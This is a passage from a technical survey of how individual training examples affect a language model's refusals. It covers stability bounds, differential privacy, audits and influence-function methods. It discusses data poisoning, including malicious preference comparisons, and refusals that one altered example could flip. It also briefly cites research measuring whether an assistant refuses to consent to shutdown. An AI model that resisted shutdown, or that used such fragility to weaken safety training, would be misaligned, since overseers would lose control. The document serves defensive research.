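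|---|---|---|
| Convex with a penalty, γ = 1 | Small and constant | 0.020 |
| Convex | 0.1/t for 30,000 steps | 0.022 |
| Non-convex, β = 10 | 0.1/t for 30,000 steps | 0.155 |
| Non-convex, β = 10 | 0.001 for 30,000 steps | None below 1 |

The guarantee is even weaker for small datasets. With the same constants, three passes through a fine-tuning set of 100 examples give a limit of 1.56. Even a useful bound would cover only the effect of replacing one of those examples, not that of the whole fine-tuning stage.

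### How well the assumptions fit real networks

Nobody knows *L* or β for a large language model. Both are maximums over all inputs and all parameter values that training might reach, so the longest gradient in an actual run shows only that *L* is at least that large. Developers often clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a chosen length, and Hardt and colleagues point out that this limits *L*. However, the proof uses *L* to bound both how far an example can push the parameters and how much a change in the parameters can alter the loss. Clipping directly controls only how far the parameters move, so the loss on an unusual harmful request might still be very sensitive to small changes in them.

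Many networks are not smooth. The common ReLU activation function outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero and no finite β exists. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, replace smoothness with approximate smoothness, which suits such networks better.

The step sizes are a more serious problem. Under the 0.1/t schedule, the first 130 of the 30,000 steps account for half of the total step size, and the last step is 30,000 times smaller than the first. Ma and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use 1/t schedules because training is too slow. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it learned faster and was more accurate with steps that shrank like 1/√t than with 1/t steps.

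Larger steps weaken the proof very quickly. With a constant step size of 0.001 and a smoothness of 10, each shared step can multiply the distance between the two runs by 1.01. Over 30,000 steps, that distance could grow by a factor of more than 10^129.

A better proof could not fix this without further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues constructed a non-convex loss and a pair of datasets for which the distance between the runs grows exponentially under constant steps. They also showed that the convex and regularized bounds have the best possible dependence on *n* and *T*. In their examples, the data point that changes is perpendicular to every other data point, so training on the others does not reduce the difference between the two runs. Ordinary datasets contain many overlapping examples, so training on them is probably much more stable. A dataset's only example of refusing an unusual kind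 of request may come closer to the worst case.

Researchers have improved the non-convex bound in two ways. Zhang and colleagues proved a tighter bound for 1/t steps when *T* is larger than *n*. With the values of the worked example, the part that depends on *n* and *T* shrinks by a factor of nearly 60, although the constants omitted from this comparison could change the result. Ma and colleagues proved a bound for steps that shrink more slowly, like 1/√t. They study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number, so only the direction of the parameter vector affects the predicted class. As the vector's length changes during training, steps of order 1/√t can turn its direction as slowly as steps of order 1/t would. Their theorem covers binary classification with noisy labels, whereas a language model chooses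 among many thousands of tokens.

Despite these problems, stability has an advantage over other theories of generalization. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that competing bounds include a term for how strongly the trained model depends on its data. That term is practically impossible to compute for deep networks trained with SGD or Adam, the optimizer used for most language models. Stability bounds replace it with a property of the training procedure. But a developer assessing fragility wants to know how strongly the model depends on its data, and a worst-case constant is a crude substitute for that.

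### From a limit on loss to a limit on refusals

A tight limit on how much the loss can change does not necessarily limit how much the refusal rate can change. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to refusing each of 440 harmful requests and 0.49 to complying. Under greedy decoding, it refuses all of them. If changing one training example lowers the probability of refusing to 0.49, the model complies with all of them, but the loss on each refusal, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, rises by only 0.04.

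*Stable Policy Learning* gives a condition that excludes such jumps. If a procedure's scores are stable, its decisions are stable too, provided that a small change in the score changes the decision by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Sampling satisfies this condition, but greedy decoding violates it because it turns a continuous probability into a yes-or-no choice. If the same model sampled its answers, its refusal rate would fall only from 51% to 49%. A developer who wants a stability guarantee should therefore measure the average probability of refusing instead of counting greedy refusals. However, this average may not describe the deployed system if users receive greedy answers.

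Losses are also a coarse measure of rare harm. When the probability of refusing falls from 99.9% to 98%, the loss rises by about 0.02, well within the 0.155 of the worked example. But the rate of harmful answers rises twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

### Stability of preference training

The classical bounds treat training as minimizing a loss on fixed examples, but in RLHF the model learns from rewards for its own answers. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that maximizes reward while a penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference model. They describe each prompt-response pair by a list of numerical features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features and that the true rewards are known for the training prompts.

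The main condition is feature coverage. As the number of prompts n grows, the features in the training set must span more of the possible directions, until a new prompt contains little that is unfamiliar. The gap between the model's performance on training prompts and on new ones is then of order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. For a model trained with T stochastic gradient steps, the shortfall from the best possible policy includes another term of order T^(−1/8). Halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

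Li and colleagues compare two datasets that differ in one prompt, and they assume the rewards are correct. In practice, a reward model learns from people's comparisons, and a mislabeled or malicious comparison can corrupt the reward. Their theory leaves out this route, which is probably the most important one for poisoning. The assumption of feature coverage is also doubtful for safety, because attackers look for requests that the training prompts did not cover.

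Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, consider the step from comparisons to a preference model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. They distinguish how far one comparison can move the preference model from how far a change in the preference model can move the language model. The penalty for departing from the reference model reduces only the second effect.

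Theorists often hope for a stability constant of order 1/n, as in the regularized convex case. Horwitz and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for a preference model that is a deep network trained with SGD, and that n^(−1/2) is the best one can generally assume. Ignoring constant factors, 1/n is 0.0001 for 10,000 comparisons, while n^(−1/2) is 0.01. Because the effects of several changes add up, altering 100 comparisons, or 1% of the data, could use up the weaker limit.

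This argument concerns what theory can justify, and Horwitz and colleagues did not measure the stability of any preference model. Their guarantee also weakens as the number of possible responses grows. In the version with explicit constants, the limit is proportional to that number raised to the power of 1.5. If each response is a single token from a vocabulary of 256,000, this factor alone is about 130 million, and it is far larger for real responses because they are much longer.

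### Imposing stability with differential privacy

Instead of trying to prove that an existing training procedure is stable, a developer can modify the procedure to make it so. Differential privacy does this. It was designed to protect the people whose information appears in a dataset, by ensuring that nobody can tell much about any one record from the result. A procedure *A* is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

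P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

for every pair of datasets that differ in one example and every set *O* of possible outcomes. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The outcome can be anything a developer observes about the trained model, including a harmful answer to a random request from a fixed test. The guarantee therefore applies directly to the rate of harmful answers, averaged over training runs, unlike a bound on the loss. Suppose that ε = 2, δ = 0 and the rate is 0.1%. Changing one example can multiply the rate by at most e², or about 7.39, which would raise it to about 0.74%. Changing *k* examples can multiply it by at most e^(2k), a property called group privacy.

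| Examples changed | Largest multiplier | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

The guarantee is strong for one example but disappears by the fourth. It is most useful when the initial rate is very low. If a loss could start anywhere between 0 and 1, ε = 2 only ensures that one example changes the average by at most 0.76, a much looser limit than the 0.155 in the worked SGD example.

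Differential privacy also limits how much changing one training example can raise the chance of a rare bad training run. If one run in a thousand produces a dangerous model, changing one example can raise this to at most about seven in a thousand.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of SGD. At each step, the software clips every example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise. Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. The guarantee does not require the loss to be smooth or convex, so it holds for large neural networks.

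### VaultGemma and the cost in capability

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest model with public weights trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10^(−10), and applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it with large batches, about 518,000 sequences in each step, to keep the noise small relative to the combined gradient.

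The guarantee compares training with a sequence to training with that sequence blanked out. Replacing a sequence counts as two changes, blanking out the old one and filling in the new one, so a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% could rise to 5.5% after one replacement. Each copy of a repeated sequence also counts separately, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. For a document with seven copies, the bound multiplies the rate by e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee offers no useful protection.

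The guarantee also covers only the pretraining data. The influence of any pretraining sequence would remain limited after fine-tuning. But if a developer used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse, nothing would limit the influence of the refusal examples or of a customer's data.

The loss of capability is large. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without privacy. On HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion, VaultGemma scored 39% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61%. Google's team says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

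*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of claims were correct when models wrote encyclopedia articles. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. The older GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before the test articles existed.

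Private fine-tuning did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 articles and found that private fine-tuning did not significantly affect what the model already knew from pretraining. On articles about AI, the original model's accuracy was 32.9%. After fine-tuning, it was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 taught the model nothing measurable about these topics. A developer might therefore be able to add private safety training to an ordinary pretrained model without losing much general knowledge, but the model might learn little from the safety examples.

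### Auditing the guarantee

A privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on sensitivity. The true sensitivity may be much lower, or it may exceed the limit if the software contains a mistake. An audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor chooses an example that is likely to have a large effect, trains many models with it and many without it, and compares how often some outcome occurs. If the outcome has probability *p* in one group and *q* in the other, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(p/q).

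Leave-one-out and leave-k-out experiments can therefore also serve as audits. In the earlier example of two identical refusals, removing both raised the attack success rate from 2% to 30%. If these rates are averages over training runs, ε for the pair is at least ln(15), or about 2.7. By group privacy, ε for a single example must be at least 1.35, although removing either refusal alone had no effect.

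The number of training runs limits what an audit can show. Suppose an outcome occurs in all 100 runs with the example and in none of the 100 without it. The 95% confidence limits are then a lower limit of about 97% for the first rate and an upper limit of about 3% for the second, which shows only that ε is at least about 3.5. Another example might have a larger effect than the one the auditor chose. An audit can therefore prove that a procedure is more sensitive than its developer claims, but not that it is stable.

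Google's team ran a narrower check on VaultGemma. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and tested whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. This is good evidence against memorized passages but weaker evidence about fragility, since an example can change a model's behavior even if the model can't recite it.

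### The cost of ignoring rare examples

Stability has a more basic drawback than lost accuracy, because it limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Suppose that only one training example shows how to refuse a certain unusual request, and that without it the model would refuse 1% of the time. With ε = 2, adding the example can raise the refusal rate to at most 7.4%, since the multiplier that limits the effect of a poisoned example applies equally to a useful one.

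According to Vitaly Feldman's theory of memorization, many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases, each with only one or a few training examples. Each rare case adds little to the average error, but together they can add a lot. If a rare case resembles nothing else in the data, a model can handle it well only by memorizing its example, which makes the model sensitive to that example's removal. Feldman's experiments with Zhang support the theory for images, since most of the strong dependencies they found in ImageNet involved just one training image.

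Safety data probably have a long tail too. A dataset may contain thousands of refusals to explain how to build a bomb and only one about an obscure toxin. Because requests about the toxin are rare, a model that mishandles them could still have a high average refusal rate, but one such answer might do more harm than many ordinary failures.

More examples of each rare case could help. With three examples instead of one, the guarantee for ε = 2 would allow the refusal rate to rise from 1% to over 99%. But the noise can prevent learning even when the guarantee would allow it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even the facts that appeared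 900 times in total. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, and larger batches would reduce the effect of the noise. Still, it suggests that a developer who applied strong privacy to safety training would need far more examples of each rare danger than most safety datasets contain.

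## Estimating an example's effect without retraining

Influence functions take far less computation than retraining and are more specific than stability bounds. However, an influence function is a derivative, so it describes the effect of very small changes to the data and requires a measurement function that varies smoothly with the model's parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over *n* examples,

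J(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)].

Koh and Liang give one example *z* a small extra weight *u*, so that training minimizes J(θ) + u × ℓ(θ; z), and work out how far the minimum moves.

1. At the new minimum θ(u), the slope is zero: ∇J(θ(u)) + u∇ℓ(θ(u); z) = 0.
2. When *u* is small, θ(u) is close to θ*, where the slope of *J* was zero. The slope of *J* at θ(u) is therefore about H(θ(u) − θ*), where *H* is the Hessian. Dropping terms much smaller than *u* leaves H(θ(u) − θ*) + u∇ℓ(θ*; z) ≈ 0.
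3. Solving for the movement and dividing by *u* gives the rate at which the parameters change: dθ/du = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*; z).
4. By the chain rule, the rate at which the measurement φ changes is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z).

The last factor is the example's gradient. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ enlarges its effect in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient of φ then isolates the part of the parameter change that alters the measurement.

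Removing an example takes away its weight of 1/n, so *u* is −1/n and the estimated leave-one-out effect is

Δ(i) ≈ −I(zᵢ)/n.

The same calculation covers removing, adding and rewriting an example. Adding a second copy of zᵢ has an estimated effect of +I(zᵢ)/n, and rewriting *z* as *z′* has an estimated effect of [I(z′) − I(z)]/n.

If φ measures harmfulness, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight makes the model more harmful, so its leave-one-out effect is negative. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite sign because it reduces the example's weight instead of increasing it. The meaning of the sign also depends on φ. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures the loss on a test case, so positive scores mark examples that hurt performance, whereas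 they would mark helpful examples if φ were the log-probability of the correct answer.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training reached it, and that the change in the example's weight is small. Neural networks violate the first two assumptions, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. As Bae and colleagues point out, retraining may therefore produce a different network if it starts from different parameters or runs for longer, and the influence function does not estimate either effect.

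### A worked example

Fitting a mean satisfies the first two assumptions exactly, so any error in the estimate comes from the third. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, which minimizes the average of the losses ½(θ − x)². Each loss has gradient θ − x and second derivative 1, so *H* is 1. At θ = 4, the gradient for the value 10 is −6. If the measurement is the mean itself, the influence of that value is 6, and the estimated effect of removing it is −6/5, or −1.2. Removing it actually lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5.

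The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five losses, but only four-fifths of that curvature remains after the removal. Dividing −1.2 by 0.8 gives the correct −1.5. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction as an extra curvature term, which they drop because it is small. For a mean of *n* values, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n times the true effect, so with 6,000 values the error is below 0.02%.

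The error grows with the number of values removed. For *k* removed values out of *n*, the estimate is (n − k)/n times the true effect. Removing both 4 and 10 has an estimated effect of 0 − 1.2 = −1.2, but it actually lowers the mean by 2.

The underestimate is mild for a mean, because every value contributes the same curvature. In a language model, an example unlike any other might supply most of the curvature in the direction of its own gradient. If it supplied 90% of that curvature and the loss were quadratic, removing it would leave only a tenth, and the true effect would be ten times the estimate. The only refusal about an obscure toxin in the training data could be such an example. Influence functions may therefore underestimate fragility most when a behavior depends on a single example.

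### Making the curvature manageable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by calculating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇φ once, with an iterative method, and then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient. Each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of iterations.

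Another problem is that the Hessian of a partly trained network can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the formula then breaks down. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, *G*, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. For the usual losses, its curvature is never negative. They then add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping:

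I(z) ≈ −∇φᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where the *I* next to λ is the identity matrix.

Damping makes the calculation possible but shrinks some effects much more than others. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.99 in a direction with a curvature of 1, and from 1,000 to about 91 in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values. The damped formula therefore estimates a limited adjustment to the existing model, which may be much smaller than the effect of retraining from scratch.

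*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes how Anthropic estimated influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The method uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries, while the two smaller ones have 10⁸ each. EK-FAC then uses actual gradients to correct the amount of curvature in each direction these matrices define.

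EK-FAC leaves out any curvature that links different layers. Grosse and colleagues also held the attention layers fixed, even though these carry information between tokens. Leaving out attention may matter little. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that doing so did not substantially reduce accuracy, but the layers analyzed in its test model had only about 1.6 million parameters.

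Once the curvature can be computed efficiently, the training gradients require the most computation. Computing them for an entire pretraining dataset takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues sometimes searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the model's answer, which could miss text related to it only in meaning. They also compressed the gradients of many measurements so that a single pass through the training data could cover them all. The computation is much less of an obstacle for safety fine-tuning, because a set of 6,000 examples has only 6,000 gradients.

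### Compressed gradients and gradient products

TRAK and LoGra reduce the computation further by compressing each example's gradient. TRAK multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, so a researcher can store the short lists and do the remaining calculations with them. The projection adds some random error, which grows as the lists get shorter. A later method, LoRIF, stores each compressed gradient even more compactly. Reddy and colleagues report that LoRIF extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters, and their own version needs 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

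TracIn uses only gradients and ignores curvature. A training step of size α on example *z* changes the measurement by about −α∇φᵀ∇ℓ(z). TracIn adds up these gradient products over several checkpoints saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate at that point (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026). The sum approximates the direct effect of training on the example, but leaves out how later steps on other examples strengthen or undo that effect.

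Suppose two examples have equally long gradients and φ is equally sensitive to both. One gradient points in a direction where the curvature is 1, and the other in a direction where it is 0.01. Their gradient products are equal, but the influence function is 100 times as large for the second example. Koh and Liang also tested the effect of ignoring curvature, using a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many of them made the classifier less confident in the correct answer.

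Some methods also divide each gradient by its length. LESS, which selects fine-tuning data, compares only the gradients' directions so that long answers do not dominate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) normalizes influence scores for a similar reason. Normalization can make a list of top examples more informative, but the scores no longer estimate how much the measurement would change.

| Method | What it leaves out | What the scores can provide |
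|---|---|---|
| Influence function with the exact Hessian | The change in curvature after a removal | Sizes of small effects, if training reached a unique minimum |
| EK-FAC with damping | Curvature between layers and large movements in flat directions | A ranking |
| TRAK, LoGra | Detail lost in compression | A ranking |
| TracIn | All curvature | A ranking |
| Normalized gradient products | Curvature and gradient length | A ranking |

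In principle, EK-FAC and TRAK also estimate the size of an example's effect. But when Ilyas and Engstrom compared both with actual retraining, the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Unless researchers have checked the scores against retraining, a developer should use them only to decide which examples to investigate first, not to claim, for example, that removing an example would raise the attack success rate by two points.

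### Differentiating through the whole training run

A researcher can avoid the assumptions about the minimum by differentiating the training process itself. Each training step calculates new parameters from the current ones and the weights of the examples in the batch, so the researcher can use the chain rule to trace the effect of an example's weight through all the later steps to the final measurement.

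Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Training takes one step halfway to 4 and another halfway to 10, so the parameter goes from 0 to 2 and then to 6. If the two examples have weights w₁ and w₂, the final value is

2w₁ + 5w₂ − w₁w₂.

Both weights are 1 in the actual run, where the derivative is 1 for the first example and 4 for the second. The first example's derivative is 1 because the first step moved the parameter by 2 and the second step halved that difference. Setting either weight alone to zero changes the result by exactly the predicted amount, even though two steps are far too few for training to converge. Removing both examples lowers the result by 6, but the derivatives add up to only 5. The difference of 1 comes from the product w₁w₂, which is the interaction between the examples.

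For a real model, the obstacle is memory, because the calculation runs backward through training and needs the model's state at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the most direct approach would require terabytes of storage even for a toy digit classifier. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. It divides the run into segments, saves the state at the start of each, and divides a segment again when it needs the states inside. With ten segments at each level, a run of 1,000 steps would need roughly 30 saved states and about four times as many training steps as usual. The result is a metagradient, the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weights of the examples.

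An exact derivative can still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often produced metagradients that were infinite or did not help to improve the training setup. This happens because the outcome can change erratically as the weights change, so the slope at one point poorly predicts the outcome a short distance away. They test for this by training three times, with no change to the data, a small change and twice that change, and checking whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, widening the network, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its final outputs all made training smoother, with a small loss of accuracy.

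### MAGIC's accuracy and cost

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses REPLAY to compute the metagradient with respect to every example's weight. It predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the derivatives for the group's members and reversing the sign. Ilyas and Engstrom tested these predictions with the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation, and used the same seed for every retraining run.

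For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96 when 1% of the data was missing, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, was also fine-tuned on general instructions and tested on questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. MAGIC's predictions of its loss on these questions had a correlation of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size without rescaling.

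MAGIC did better partly because it predicts how one particular run would have turned out, which is what Ilyas and Engstrom measured, while methods such as TRAK estimate the average over many runs. Still, the results show that an influence function can be very accurate for a neural network when researchers compute it exactly, so much of the error in earlier estimates on these tasks came from approximations.

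The accuracy depends on several conditions:

- **A fixed seed.** Estimating the training procedure's average effect requires repeating the calculation with other seeds.
- **Smooth training.** The developer may have to modify the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training are enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data in those early steps. This is less of a problem for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model anyway.
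- **Access to the full run.** The calculation needs the data, the code, the order of the batches and the state of the optimizer. An outside auditor who has only the released model can't perform it.
- **A small change.** The correlation falls as more data is removed, because the effects no longer follow a straight line.
- **One calculation per measurement.** Each costs three to five times as much as training the model.

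Safety evaluations can meet the last condition by averaging over many prompts, because the average is a single measurement. Suppose a developer has a differentiable measure of harmfulness, averaged over 440 requests. One calculation would estimate the influence of each of the 6,000 fine-tuning examples on that average, using as much compute as three to five training runs. Repeating it with ten seeds would take the compute of 30 to 50 runs. By the earlier estimate, retraining on random subsets would take about 15,000 runs to detect effects of 0.1 points. However, attributing each of the 440 responses separately would take the compute of up to 1,320 to 2,200 runs.

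### Sharing the cost between measurements

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to attribute many responses separately. Because differentiation is linear, one REPLAY calculation can give the influence scores for any weighted combination of responses. They compute scores for a few combinations and use them to approximate the scores for every response. They also make an extra pass through training for each combination to find how closely each response's scores match those already computed.

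They propose two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE aims to reproduce the table of influence scores with the smallest total error, so it concentrates on the responses with the largest scores. SPELL gives each response equal importance and aims for a high linear datamodeling score. Chen and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on short children's stories. For 500 responses and random removals of 1% of the data, SPELL and the exact method scored as follows:

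| Method | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 calculations | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 calculations | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, 500 calculations | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods tested, including random combinations, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 calculations. But using a tenth of the computation still meant losing more than half of the accuracy. The exact method also did worse on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the data was missing, scoring 0.78, while its score for the language model stayed above 0.99. The fine-tuning was short and used a low learning rate, which may explain why its effects were nearly additive.

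On CIFAR-10, the quarter of responses most sensitive to the training data accounted for 99% of the total squared influence, so MAGE can achieve a tiny overall error while doing badly on the less sensitive responses. In one test, it scored 0.92 on the most sensitive quarter and 0.35 on the least sensitive, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. A developer looking for individual requests the model might stop refusing should therefore not rely on a low overall error.

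These methods all add up the separate effects of examples, so they miss interactions between them. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) includes higher-order derivatives, which describe terms such as w₁w₂ in the two-step example. The method summarizes these derivatives by differentiating in random directions during training, before anyone chooses what to measure or which examples to remove. In theory, it can make the error as small as desired, but the computation and storage it needs grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 requires about 100 times the usual computation and enough storage for about 100 models.

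Gunn's proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, which Gunn calls stability, though it differs from uniform stability. The evidence for this so far comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. The assumption may fail for safety behaviors that change abruptly once enough examples are missing.

### Measurements that can be differentiated

Influence functions and metagradients require a measurement that changes smoothly with the parameters. Under greedy decoding, the attack success rate changes in jumps. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same, so the rate's derivative is zero. A rate measured from sampled answers has the same problem, because the count of harmful answers still changes in jumps.

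The probability of a harmful answer, unlike the count, changes smoothly. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every harmful answer the model could give, which is impossible. A researcher can estimate its gradient by sampling answers, summing the gradients of the log-probabilities of the harmful ones, and dividing by the total number of samples. But if 0.1% of answers are harmful, 1,000 samples will contain one on average, and the estimate will depend almost entirely on that answer.

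Researchers therefore use a differentiable stand-in. Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of a fixed answer to a given prompt, such as an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. Gunn suggests using the probability that the model produces a particular text. To measure refusal, a developer could average the log-probability of a standard refusal over many harmful requests.

A stand-in for a behavior can change while the behavior stays the same. If training makes "I can't help with that" less likely and "I won't assist with this" more likely, the log-probability of the first falls even though the model refuses just as often. Log-probabilities also exaggerate changes in very unlikely answers. Users would never notice a harmful answer's probability rising from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, but that rise adds 4.6 to the answer's log-probability, as much as a rise from 1% to 100%.

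Another option is to smooth the jump. Koh and Liang tried this with a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Influence estimates based on the original loss greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they replaced the corner with a narrow curve only in the influence calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects. A wider curve still gave 0.91.

For a simplified model that either refuses or complies, let *m* be the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. A smooth version of the compliance count is the average over requests of

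1 / (1 + e^(m/t)).

This is the average probability of complying when *t* is 1, and it approaches the greedy count as *t* approaches zero. A small *t* matches the reported rate more closely but brings the derivative close to zero for any request on which the model is confident. If the model refuses with probability 0.99, the derivative with respect to *m* is about −0.01 when *t* is 1, but practically zero when *t* is 0.1. The influence scores would then reflect only the requests on which the model was already close to complying, and we would miss training examples that weaken a confident refusal.

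## Checking the estimates on large networks

With a differentiable measurement, a developer can compute influence scores for a large network, but the scores can still be wrong. Researchers have found several kinds of error, with different causes and different consequences for safety work.

### Scores that disagree with retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They varied the network's depth and width, the test example, and weight decay, which is a penalty on large parameters. Their smallest network, a flower classifier, allowed them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it,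 while the curvature of the loss rose.

The estimates were less accurate for larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. Weight decay did not reliably improve the estimates, since three of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave better ones without it. In the small digit classifier, the estimates were accurate for the 100 training examples with the highest scores but much worse for examples around the 30th percentile. A developer who checks only the highest-scoring examples will therefore overestimate how accurate the estimates are for the rest.

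On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations between the estimated and retrained values were below 0.15 for two test images. The retrained values were themselves unreliable. To obtain them, Basu and colleagues removed one image and trained the finished model for two more passes through the data. When they ran the same two passes with every image included, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Extra training alone could therefore change the loss far more than removing one image in 1.2 million. The low correlations could reflect errors in either the estimates or the retrained values, and Basu and colleagues suggested testing the removal of groups of images instead.

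### Five sources of the mismatch

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original initial parameters (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). The two lead to the same place only if the loss has a unique minimum.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
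- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped before the loss reached a minimum. Retraining then changes the model partly because it trains for longer.
- Linearization error comes from treating the response to a removal as a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each stage. The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, from regression to language modeling. In most of the neural networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. For a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part of the mismatch. But linearization error rose sharply when they removed a larger share of the data.

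A better solver would therefore barely improve the match with retraining. More damping reduces both errors but widens the proximity gap, so it can make the calculation more accurate while moving the result further from the effect of retraining.

### The question influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that includes the three gaps on purpose, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training converged. For the removal of example *z*, the PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

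(1/n) × [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) × ℓ(θ; z) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖².

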